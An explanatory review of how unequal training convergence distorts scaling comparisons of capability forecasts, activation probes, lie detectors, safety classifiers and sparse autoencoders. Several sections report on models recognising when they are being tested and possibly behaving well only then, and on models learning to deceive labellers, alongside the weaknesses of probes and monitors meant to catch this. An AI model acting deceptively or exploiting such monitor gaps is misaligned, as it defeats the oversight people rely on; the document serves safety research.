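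Even with suitable data, the relationship is often irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' experiments. Performance closely fitted a straight line on only 18 of them (39%) after a standard transformation of the loss. On the rest, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or showed no clear trend.

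The choice of text for measuring loss could also reverse a comparison. On a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one web dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text. The order flipped when they measured loss on computer code.

The 39% figure is compatible with the overlapping curves that Du and colleagues found, because it measures how often a simple extrapolation works, not whether size matters at equal loss. Models of every size can follow the same curve even if it bends sharply, and Lourie and colleagues would count such a task as irregular. The figure also comes from a single set of experiments and could be quite different elsewhere. On one task, the trend changed direction in the first set of models but was clean in a second set.

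### Forecasting dangerous abilities from smaller models

These experiments used exam questions, arithmetic, copying and similar tasks, so applying their results to dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, is an extrapolation. The results suggest that a small model's failure is weak evidence about a larger model, or about the same model after more training. For example, GPT-3 failed on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance on that test at 540 billion parameters, without the major architectural change they had suggested.

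Parameter count is a poor way to decide which models need testing. In the worked example, an ability that appears at 2.8 billion parameters with 300 billion training tokens appears at 1 billion parameters with 15 trillion tokens. Developers now routinely train small models on that many tokens, so a size threshold based on an older model family could miss a small model that has the ability.

Loss is a better guide within one developer's models if the training text stays similar. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), researchers have extrapolated losses to roughly 20 times the training computation of the runs they fitted. But to turn a predicted loss into a warning, a forecaster must know the loss at which the ability appears. Finding that value directly requires at least one model that already has the ability.

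Fine-tuning may make a trend visible earlier. When models were fine-tuned on practice questions, a trend on MMLU appeared at about one twenty-third of the computation otherwise needed, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that forecasts based on fine-tuned models may suit safety purposes. Testing after fine-tuning is especially relevant if outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model themselves. A failure after fine-tuning is more reassuring than a failure without it, but the model could still be below the threshold at which the ability appears.

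Evaluators should also test more than one training run where practical. If 30% of runs at some size learn a dangerous ability, testing one run would miss it 70% of the time, while testing five independent runs would miss it about 17% of the time. Repeated runs are practical mainly for small models, where they could show that an ability is becoming more likely before most models have it.

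## Probes and monitors compared across model sizes

A model's answers don't always reveal what it has learned, so safety researchers also train probes on its activations. They compare probes across model sizes to see whether larger models more clearly represent deception, harm or being tested. A developer first trains each language model, and a researcher then trains a probe on it. Either round of training can end further from convergence at one size than at another.

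### How a researcher trains a probe

The researcher first collects labelled examples, such as true and false statements. They run each one through the model and save the activations at one layer, often those for the last token. If the layer is d numbers wide, each example becomes a list h of d numbers, and the probe turns it into a score:

score = σ(w · h + b),

where w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until positive examples tend to score higher than negative ones.

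The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

The researcher also has to choose a layer, a regularisation strength (the size of a penalty on large weights) and a stopping point. The same choices may suit one model size better than another. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tried every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models and found that the best layer was always 64% to 80% of the way through the model. Reading the last layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.084 for the 0.5B model and by only 0.018 for the 72B model, so a researcher who always read the last layer would overstate the larger model's advantage by 0.066.

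The number of labels matters most. A probe on a wider model has more weights to fit, but it may still need fewer labels if the model separates true from false statements more clearly. Suppose the probe's direction is the difference between the average activations on n true and n false statements. Let the population averages lie a distance δ apart, and let each of the d activations vary independently with standard deviation s. The random error in the estimated difference then has an expected squared length of 2ds²/n, which is small compared with δ² only if n is much larger than 2ds²/δ². A larger model's probe therefore needs fewer labels if δ²/s² grows faster than d.

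### A law for probe error

Wu and Wei measured how model size and the number of labels together affect probe performance. Many public safety datasets were unsuitable because their labels are too easy to guess from individual words. On half of the 14 public datasets for which they report this result, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B reached an AUROC of 0.90 with only 32 labels, which leaves little room for model size to make a difference.

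They therefore built six datasets with up to a million examples each, covering truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the true statement is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one is that he served in the Marine Corps.

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with ten label counts from 32 to a million and three random seeds for each combination. They used a simple probe that reads the last token at one layer and a larger one that reads every token at every layer. For the all-layer probe, the error, defined as 1 − AUROC, followed

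E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), with E(N) = A · N^(−α),

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. E(N) is the probe's floor, the error it would reach with unlimited labels. A probe with no labels starts at 0.5 and has covered half the distance to its floor after B/√N labels.

For the Qwen2.5 models on the truth dataset, A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. These constants give the 0.5B model a floor of 0.175 and a half-way point of about 4,800 labels. The 72B model has a floor of 0.059 and a half-way point of about 400 labels. The next table applies the law to these two models. Its figures are calculated from the rounded constants and are not Wu and Wei's measurements. The slope is the exponent of a power law drawn through the two models' errors.

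| Labels for each probe | Distance to floor covered, 0.5B | Distance to floor covered, 72B | Error, 0.5B | Error, 72B | Gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.7% | 7% | 0.498 | 0.467 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 17% | 71% | 0.444 | 0.185 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 68% | 96% | 0.280 | 0.076 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.5% | nearly 100% | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

With 32 labels, the 0.5B and 72B probes both perform close to chance, so size seems not to matter. With 1,000 labels, the effect of size looks too large when measured by the gap in AUROC, which is more than twice its final value, but too small when measured by the slope, which is shallower than the true 0.22. With 10,000 labels, the slope is steeper than 0.22 because the 72B probe has almost converged while the 0.5B probe still has a third of its improvement left to make.

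When probes are trained on the same number of labels, the smaller models' probes are further from convergence. The reverse is usually true in pre-training, where larger models have more left to learn than smaller ones after the same number of tokens.

The law's predictions differ from the 70 Qwen2.5 measurements by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at worst. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the half-way points were about 8,200 labels for the 0.5B model and 240 for the 72B model, which are further apart than the shared formula implies. With those values the four slopes become 0.02, 0.23, 0.31 and 0.22, so the distortion at 10,000 labels is probably larger than in the table.

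Giving the small model more labels only partly corrects the slope unless both probes are close to their floors. Under the law, the 0.5B model needs 12 times as many labels as the 72B model to cover the same share of the distance to its floor. If both covered 90%, the AUROC gap would be 90% of its final value, but the slope would be only 0.14, because the remaining 10% adds a few hundredths to both errors and so raises the smaller error by a larger proportion.

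### How far the law extends

Probe error fell with model size for both kinds of probe in all 30 combinations of task and family, so the benefit of size extends beyond Qwen2.5 and beyond facts. The strength of the benefit varied a lot. On the truth dataset, the all-layer probe's exponents ranged from 0.10 for Ministral-3 to 0.41 for Qwen3.5.

Comparing two neighbouring sizes is unreliable even with a million labels. Wu and Wei refitted the exponent on pairs of adjacent Qwen2.5 models and got values from −0.08 to 0.57. When they used four adjacent sizes, the values ranged only from 0.17 to 0.25.

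The number of labels a probe needs also differs between model families. At 8 billion parameters, the half-way point on the truth dataset is about 140 labels for Qwen3.5 and 1,200 for Qwen2.5. If a study pools families, gives each probe 500 labels, and draws its larger models from the newer family, this difference could look like an effect of size.

Base models and instruction-tuned models shouldn't be pooled either. With the simple probe, the fitted B was 16 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and 281 for the base ones.

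The square root in the law is a compromise between the five families. Fitted separately for each family, the all-layer probe's exponent on N in the label term ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. It was always positive, which supports the claim that larger models need fewer labels, even though their probes have far more weights to fit. The all-layer probe has 21,504 weights on the 0.5B model and 655,360 on the 72B model.

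How the two kinds of probe compare also depends on the number of labels. With a million labels on the truth dataset, the all-layer probe had its biggest advantage over the simple one on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model, 0.08 in AUROC, and almost none on the 32B and 72B models. With 10,000 labels, it beat the simple probe on models of 14B and above but not on smaller ones, which might lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the more complex probe suits only large models.

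### A signal that appears only with enough examples

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) shows how a small label budget can make a signal look absent. The probes are meant to detect when a model predicts a token worse than its confidence suggests. A probe's score is the rank correlation between its output and the model's loss on each token, after controlling for the model's confidence and the overall strength of its activations. Carmichael treats 0.15 as the detection limit because random and underpowered probes score near or below it.

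These labels are easy to collect, since every token of text supplies one. Carmichael therefore set the number of examples in proportion to the model's width, with a standard of 350 per dimension. But the results for Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is 896 dimensions wide, depended heavily on how many examples were used.

| Examples per dimension | Score for Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|
| 150 to 450 | 0.145 to 0.153 |
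| 600 | 0.215 |
| 800 | 0.232 |
| 1,000 | 0.248 |

At the standard budget, the 0.5B model would have scored about 0.15 and the 1.5B model 0.275, which would look like an ability emerging between the two sizes. With 1,000 examples per dimension, the 0.5B model scored within the larger Qwen2.5 models' range of 0.21 to 0.28. Its score was still rising, so even that probe may not have converged.

Repeating the experiment with different seeds would not have exposed the problem. The standard deviation of the scores across seeds was 0.020 at 600 examples per dimension but only 0.005 at 150, where all the probes had the same shortage of examples and arrived at the same weak result. A probe can therefore have narrow error bars without having converged.

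The probes may have lacked training updates as well as examples. Carmichael trained every probe for 20 passes in batches of 4,096, so probes given more examples also received more updates. For a probe on the 0.5B model, these settings imply about 660 updates at 150 examples per dimension and 2,600 at 600. Training on the smaller set for more passes would show how much of the improvement came from longer training. Wu and Wei reduced this risk by giving every all-layer probe at least 12,000 updates, however few labels it had.

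Scaling the number of examples with width put the small model at a disadvantage. Qwen2.5 1.5B is 1,536 dimensions wide, so 350 examples per dimension come to 537,600. The 0.5B model's signal appeared at 600 examples per dimension, which gives the same total. Giving both models the same number of examples would have been fairer here than giving them the same number per dimension. That fits Wu and Wei's finding that probes on smaller models don't need fewer labels just because the models have fewer weights.

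### When the model's training changes the result

Undertrained probes can't explain everything Carmichael found. Most Pythia models scored between 0.21 and 0.38, but the 410M and 1.4B models scored about 0.10. Carmichael reports that these two stayed low at budgets well above where the Qwen signal appeared. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer did not raise their scores to the others' range either.

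The clearest comparison is between Pythia 1B and 1.4B. Both are 2,048 dimensions wide, so their probes had the same number of weights and the same budget. Carmichael trained new probes at ten checkpoints of each model, including these six.

| Pre-training tokens | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 2B | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 34B | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 67B | 0.252 | 0.113 |
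| 134B | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 300B | 0.246 | 0.106 |

The same recipe found a strong signal in the 1.4B model early in training, so the recipe suits a model of that shape. The signal faded later because something about the model changed, even as its predictions kept improving. Further pre-training therefore doesn't always make a property easier to detect.

Carmichael attributes the loss to the combination of 24 layers and 16 attention heads, which the 410M and 1.4B models share. A second 1.4B model, trained on text with duplicates removed, also scored 0.10. But no other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the suite can't show which of them matters. The 1.4B model also recovered temporarily at 134 billion tokens, so a comparison at that checkpoint would have found little difference between the two models.

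Pre-training also affected Wu and Wei's probes. They trained the simple probe on checkpoints of OLMo-3, using a million labels each time.

| Point in pre-training | Error, 7B | Error, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the first stage | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

The 32B model had the lower error at each of these points, but at the end of its first stage it was only slightly better than the released 7B model. A researcher who compared those two would see almost no benefit from size, however many labels the probes had. The law's floor therefore applies to a particular trained model, and it can fall if the developer trains that model further. Wu and Wei suggest that a fuller law would include pre-training length as well as size.

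*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tracks probe accuracy on a different task over the course of Pythia's training. Each prompt pairs several names with words, adds distracting text and asks for the word that goes with one name. The probe predicts that word from the activations at a fixed middle layer. With six pairs, guessing at random among the listed words is correct 17% of the time.

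As training continued, accuracy rose in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models and ended between 65% and 71%. In the 160M and 410M models, accuracy showed no significant trend and finished at or barely above 17%. A comparison early in training would therefore have found a smaller effect of model size than one at the end.

Pythia's 160M model was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter and its 6.9B model on 43, so the small models were not short of pre-training text in the usual sense. The final gap is therefore better evidence for a real effect of size than a gap between undertrained models would be. A shortage of labels could still contribute, since small models needed many more labels in Wu and Wei's experiments. Retraining the 160M and 410M probes on several times as many labeled examples would test this.

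Reusing an old probe is also a problem because it may no longer fit the model after further training. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a model through reinforcement learning on code. A probe trained on the starting model fell from 86% to 71% accuracy, while probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 79%. The old probe's poor fit therefore accounted for about half of the apparent loss.

### Does awareness of testing grow with size?

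In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. This matters for safety testing because a model that can do so might behave well only when it is being tested. Across 15 instruction-tuned models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, they report that this ability grows as a power law in model size.

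The study built a probe at every layer of each model, using the same 203 training examples throughout. Each probe was the difference between the average activations for test prompts and deployment prompts, so there was no stopping point or regularisation strength to choose. For each model, the study kept the probe whose AUROC on 400 other prompts was furthest from 0.5.

The experiment held the examples and the method equal, but that doesn't make the probes equally converged. In Wu and Wei's law, the distance from chance is

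0.5 − E(N, D) = (0.5 − E(N)) × share of the distance covered.

The measured result is proportional to the share of the distance covered, so a difference in convergence between model sizes directly changes the trend. Wu and Wei's simple probe is the closer match to the one used here, and its version of the law has a more gradual label term. With its constants for Qwen2.5 on the truth dataset, 203 labels would cover about 34% of the distance for a 0.27B model and 74% for a 70B model. That difference alone would more than double the measured awareness from the smaller model to the larger. The task, models and fitting method were different, so these figures only roughly indicate how large the distortion could be.

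Choosing the best layer also favours larger models, because they have more layers to choose from, but this effect is probably small. Suppose that no layer contains any signal and that half of the 400 test prompts are of each kind. The best of 20 independent layers would typically differ from chance by about 0.06, and the best of 80 by about 0.08. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real difference should be smaller still.

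The amount of pre-training also varied, including between Gemma 3 sizes. Llama 3.1 contributed only two sizes, so most of the trend depends on Gemma or on comparisons between families that differ in more than size.

The choice of model families is a more serious weakness. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of the main analysis, partly because its small models showed unusually strong awareness, and the Qwen results in their appendix don't rise with size. They cite earlier reports that Qwen's training data included benchmark material, which may be a good reason to distrust its scores. But without Qwen, the law describes only the remaining families.

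An upward trend within those families is plausible because other probes consistently improve with model size, but the exponent is too uncertain for forecasting. Retraining the probes with 50, 100, 200 and several thousand examples would be a useful check. If the trend with model size flattens as the number of examples grows, unequal convergence produced part of it. Even a converged probe would only show that the model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, not that the model behaves differently when tested.

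### Fewer positive examples for larger models

Real examples of a model deceiving its users are likely to be rare, while examples of normal behaviour are plentiful. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tests probes under these conditions on spam and honesty tasks. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones generally worked better than using equal numbers of both. Larger models needed fewer positive examples.

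FAR.AI's research summary, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, also reports that generating extra positives with a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but generating too many hurt performance.

Here the number of labels needed is the result being measured, so it isn't a confound in the same way. The finding supports Wu and Wei's with different evidence, but it has two possible explanations. A larger model's probe may approach its error floor faster, or its floor may be lower, which makes any fixed target easier to reach. If two probes had the floors calculated above for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 72B, and both had a half-way point of 1,000 labels, the first would need about 3,300 labels to reach an error of 0.25 and the second about 1,300, even though both approach their floors at the same rate. Only a full learning curve can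 separate the two explanations.

### Probes against separate classifiers

When the monitor is itself a language model, its own size can also vary. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) compared two ways of catching prompts that seek help with biological weapons. The first was a probe on a large Anthropic model, and the second was a separate classifier fine-tuned from the same model family, in sizes that cost 0.6% to 25% as much to run as the large model.

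The researchers scored each monitor on how many harmful prompts it caught while wrongly flagging between 0.1% and 10% of harmless ones. The two best probes performed better than the classifier that cost 2% as much to run as the large model, but worse than the one that cost 9% as much. By the researchers' illustrative figures, one of these probes added about 0.1% to the cost of running the large model, and the other, which appends a question to every prompt, added about 3%. Retraining only the large model's final layer worked about as well as the classifier that cost 25% as much as the large model.

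Cunningham and colleagues trained each fine-tuned classifier for one pass over the same roughly 70,000 prompts, or about 2,200 updates. They report that the smaller models had been pre-trained on data in proportion to their size, which makes this a matched-ratio comparison. They acknowledge that more pre-training, which small commercial models often get, would improve the small classifiers and might shift the comparison in their favour. The probe's equivalence to a classifier of a particular size therefore holds only for small models trained in this way.

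One pass may not bring every classifier equally close to convergence, either. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares probes with fine-tuned Llama models as the number of training examples grows. The probes used limited data about as well as a 1B classifier and better than an 8B one. The 8B classifier was still among the best monitors overall, so a comparison with only a few training examples could rank it too low. Probes on larger models tend to need fewer labels, but fine-tuning a larger monitor may take more labels.

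Matching the monitors on loss would not have solved the problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that classifiers with only a few retrained layers had a much higher loss on the training distribution than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. Much smaller models with a similar loss did far worse on the test. The researchers suggest that starting from a larger model helps a classifier generalise to unfamiliar attacks, a benefit that the loss doesn't capture.

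### Fixing the detector's hit rate

Another option is to equalize monitors' performance instead of their training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) does this for models with up to 405 billion parameters. The FAR.AI study tests whether lie detectors can stop post-training from rewarding deception.

In preference learning, a labeller chooses the better of two responses, and the model learns to produce responses like the chosen ones. A labeller who falls for a lie will reward it. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained a probe on each model's middle layer to detect lies. They sent the responses it flagged to an expensive labeller who usually prefers the truth, and the rest to a cheap one who is easier to fool.

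A probe gives a score, so the researcher has to choose the threshold above which it flags a response. For each model, Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe caught a chosen share of the lies in the fine-tuning data. When they fixed this hit rate at 99%, undetected deception after training fell from 34% for the 1B Llama model to 14% for the 405B one. The Qwen3 family, from 0.6B to 32B, showed a similar decline at high hit rates but no significant trend at hit rates of 70% or less.

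Setting every probe to the same hit rate rules out a simple form of the confound. If all the probes had used the same threshold instead, a poorly trained probe on the small model might have missed more lies during labelling, and the small model would have learned to deceive for that reason. With equal hit rates, the same share of lies reached the expensive labeller at every model size.

The probes also seem to have been close to convergence on this dataset. Their AUROC was above 0.98 at every size, so more labels could have improved it only slightly.

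The match applies only to the text used for labelling. After training on the resulting preferences, a model writes new responses, and some of its new lies may be harder to detect. If at least 34% of the 1B model's responses were undetected lies, the probe missed at least 34% of that model's lies, even though it had caught 99% of the lies in the fine-tuning data. The headline trend therefore combines how often each model learned to lie with how often the probe missed those lies.

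The Llama models of different sizes have different training histories, so equal hit rates don't mean that the models are equally trained. The same fine-tuning recipe may also leave small and large models at different distances from their final behaviour.

Any remaining difference in probe quality shows up as false alarms. At a 90% hit rate, probes trained on the same kind of data as the task flagged 0.3% of honest responses for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tried probes trained on two other datasets. At the same hit rate, these flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest responses for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Undetected deception stayed about the same, but the expensive labeller had far more honest responses to check. A trend measured at a fixed hit rate can therefore look equally good for two sets of probes when only one is cheap enough to use.

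## Sparse autoencoders of different widths

Unlike a probe, which detects only the property a researcher has labelled, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Some researchers hope that an SAE could list everything a model represents, including a tendency to lie that nobody had thought to look for. The main choice in building one is its width, the number of features in its dictionary. Wide SAEs need more training than narrow ones, so if a comparison trains every width on the same amount of text, the effects of undertraining can look like a drawback of width.

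### How researchers train and compare SAEs

A common design is the TopK SAE. For an activation x, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The matrix W_enc gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The SAE rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the k active features, weighted by their scores. Training adjusts the matrices and b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². A typical SAE might use 32 of its 16,384 features for each token.

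An older design, the ReLU SAE, keeps every positive score and adds a penalty on their total, so its number of active features can change with width or training. Using more active features reduces the error by itself, so a comparison of widths should hold this number fixed.

Besides reconstruction error, researchers check whether SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same features, since a feature that appears under only one seed may provide little information about the model. They also test whether single features detect known concepts, such as the sentiment of a review. These measures can converge at very different times.

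### Wider dictionaries need more tokens

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-2 small and on models from the GPT-4 series. They plotted one curve of the lowest error for a given compute budget, whether or not the SAE has converged, and another of the error when each SAE trains until further training barely reduces it.

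The number of tokens an SAE needed to converge grew roughly as its width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. An SAE 32 times wider therefore needs 32^0.6 = 8 times as many tokens, or about 9.5 times with the higher exponent. The table applies these exponents to an invented starting point, an SAE with 4,096 features that converges after 100 million tokens. The last column assumes 32 active features per token.

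| Features | Tokens to converge, exponent 0.6 | Tokens to converge, exponent 0.65 | Share of needed tokens in a 100M budget, exponent 0.6 | Average activations per feature in a 100M budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100M | 100M | 100% | 781,000 |
| 16,384 | 230M | 250M | 44% | 195,000 |
| 65,536 | 530M | 610M | 19% | 49,000 |
| 131,072 | 800M | 950M | 13% | 24,000 |

After 100 million tokens, the widest SAE has had an eighth of the training it needs. Error falls fastest at the start, so the SAE has made more than an eighth of its possible improvement, but it is still the least converged of the four.

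The exponents probably can't hold at every width. If tokens grow more slowly than features, each feature gets less training as the dictionary widens. At 32 times the width and 8 times the tokens, a feature is active a quarter as many times over the whole run. Gao and colleagues point out that the training signal for each feature would eventually approach zero, so extrapolating to much wider dictionaries may understate the number of tokens needed.

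The learning rate, like the token count, should change with width. The highest learning rate at which training converged was inversely proportional to the square root of width, so it was about 5.7 times lower for a dictionary 32 times wider. The best learning rate for training to convergence was also about four times lower than the best one for a fixed compute budget. Using the same learning rate for every width can therefore favour some widths, much as using a single batch size and warmup did in the first scaling laws.

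Wide SAEs also tend to have more dead features, which are features that have stopped activating. In some of Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of features died when nothing was done to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by changing the initial weights and adding a loss term that gets dead features activating again. An SAE with many dead features is narrower than its nominal width because of a training fault that better methods can largely fix.

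### What width does at convergence

For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the error as

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k),

where n is the number of features. An SAE that always predicted the average activation would score 1. With 32 active features, the formula gives an error of about 0.59 for 4,096 features and 0.42 for 131,072. Wider SAEs therefore reconstruct better even when all of them have converged. Stopping every width at the same token count would tend to hide part of this advantage, because the wide SAEs have more improvement left.

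Lower error doesn't necessarily mean better features, though. Gao and colleagues call comparing error across widths "not a fair comparison", because a larger dictionary makes low error easier to achieve. In the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature could reconstruct every activation perfectly, without explaining anything, by giving each its own direction.

Some scores, such as "loss recovered", make reconstruction look more complete than it is. To measure loss recovered, a researcher replaces a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compares the resulting loss with the loss after deleting the activations. The 16-million-feature SAE recovered 98.2% on GPT-4, but the loss with that SAE in place matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute.

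### Reconstruction settles before the features do

An SAE's error can stop falling while its features are still changing. Liu measured this in a 2026 conference paper, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, using a small transformer trained to do arithmetic modulo 113. For each feature in one SAE, Liu found the most similar direction in an SAE trained from another seed and averaged the cosine similarities, so identical dictionaries would score 1.

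Reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when agreement between seeds was still no better than between random dictionaries. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, 2.44 times the random level. Anyone who stopped training when the error levelled off would have concluded that the features were arbitrary.

Liu compares agreement against a random baseline because a wider dictionary offers more chances of a close match. In 512 dimensions, the best match has an average cosine of about 0.15 among 2,048 random directions and about 0.19 among 65,536. Raw similarity therefore rises slightly with width even if the SAEs have learned nothing.

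The same paper shows that an apparent effect of width disappeared with longer training. On Pythia-410M, Liu trained SAEs whose widths ranged from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions the activations use. Agreement between seeds had seemed to depend on whether this ratio crossed a threshold, but with enough training, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level at every width. These SAEs were fairly narrow, however. The model's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so the widest SAE had at most about 10,000 features.

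Training methods can also raise agreement temporarily. Liu tried resampling, which restarts dead features during training. Agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resampling. Since wide SAEs tend to have more dead features, a comparison soon after resampling could make them look unusually consistent.

Other properties of features can lag behind reconstruction. Researchers trained five SAEs of the same width on one language model with bilinear layers, whose computations are easier to read from the weights. Each SAE was trained for twice as long as the one before. The researchers tested how well a simple formula derived from the model's weights could predict when and how strongly each feature activated.

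| Relative training length | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Average correlation between predicted and actual activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Error fell by about a tenth, while the correlation more than tripled and was still rising. In the SAEs with the least training, features formed two groups, one well predicted and one poorly predicted. The poorly predicted group shrank with more training.

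Here, eight times as much training raised the correlation from 0.17 to 0.52 with no change in width. The two SAEs in the earlier example also differ eightfold in training, relative to what each needs, because one is 32 times wider and both stop at the same token count. If wide SAEs develop in a similar way, comparing them with narrow ones at equal tokens could make their features seem much harder to explain, when most of those features only need more training.

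### Do different seeds find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, asked whether an SAE uncovers one true set of features. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They then matched each feature to a unique partner in the other SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

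SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42% of them on Pythia-160M, while SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30% on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear meanings, so a researcher with a single SAE could miss real concepts.

The drop from 42% to 30% can't be attributed to width, because the language model also changed. Paulo and Belrose also varied one setting at a time on Pythia-160M. Overlap fell with more features and with higher k, and rose with longer training. They conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". But the SAEs in the width experiment all trained on the same 8 billion tokens, so the wider ones were probably further from convergence. Since more training raises overlap, unequal convergence may explain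 some of the decline with width.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines attribution graphs, which estimate how changing one feature would affect features in later layers. Li trained eight SAEs with 16,384 features at each of two layers of Pythia-70M. At the first layer, the SAEs reconstructed activations almost equally well, leaving between 10.90% and 10.94% of the variance unexplained. But after 200 million activations, only 19.8% of one SAE's features had a close match (a cosine above 0.9) in an SAE from another seed.

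That share was still rising with training, and Li concludes that a match rate reflects the training budget as well as the model. Narrower SAEs with 2,048 features reached 30.7% after only 101 million activations, while the wider SAEs did worse with twice the data. Unequal convergence could account for some of this apparently strong effect of width. Gao and colleagues' lower exponent implies that an SAE eight times wider needs about 3.5 times as many tokens, or roughly 350 million. By that estimate, the wide SAEs were further from convergence despite their larger budget. Li's results therefore can't establish how much of the gap would remain if both widths were equally converged.

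Training SAEs for longer doesn't always make them agree more. Two of Li's SAEs started with identical weights but saw the data in different orders, and their overlap fell to 30.0% as they trained. Much of their early agreement came from the shared starting weights. Researchers who compare SAEs from a single release should check whether the developers used the same seed for all of them, because a shared seed may make features match for reasons that have little to do with the language model.

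Repeating a small dataset may not substitute for more data. When Li trained SAEs on 12,288 distinct activations over thousands of passes, only 0.34% of features matched between seeds at the narrower width and less than 0.01% at the wider one. These runs were also shorter than the main ones, so the lack of variety in the data may not be the only cause.

Exact matching also understates what two SAEs have in common. Li found that a feature from one SAE could often be written as a combination of several features from another. At the earlier layer, such combinations approximated 71% of the feature directions, typically using five features each. Some of the mismatch therefore arises because the SAEs divide the same information into features differently.

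Several other results suggest that longer training won't remove every difference. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tracked SAEs with different numbers of active features (k) over training runs of up to 1 billion tokens. By the end, about 64% of features were stable across seeds with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256. Stability rose along an S-shaped curve for k = 64 and k = 128, but stayed near zero throughout for k = 256. Because an S-shaped curve starts flat, stability at k = 256 could still rise with more training, just as a model can stay at chance on a task before it starts to improve.

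Differences in sparsity can also exaggerate a trend with width. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched between seeds at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. However, the widest SAEs had 64 active features and the others had 32. Between the two smaller widths, which had the same number of active features, the match rate fell by only about 5 points for an eightfold increase in width.

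The training method also affects how closely SAEs agree across seeds, and stopping too early doesn't explain the effect. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with 65,000 features agreed more closely across seeds with this constraint than without it at every point in training. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more agreement between ReLU SAEs than between TopK ones at similar sparsity.

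The evidence supports Paulo and Belrose's claim that a standard TopK SAE doesn't recover a unique list of features. They trained on 8 billion tokens, 40 times Li's budget, and most features still differed between seeds. The claim that wide SAEs agree less is weaker. It has support at large widths, but at smaller widths Liu's threshold disappeared with training, and nobody in these studies trained very wide SAEs until agreement stopped changing.

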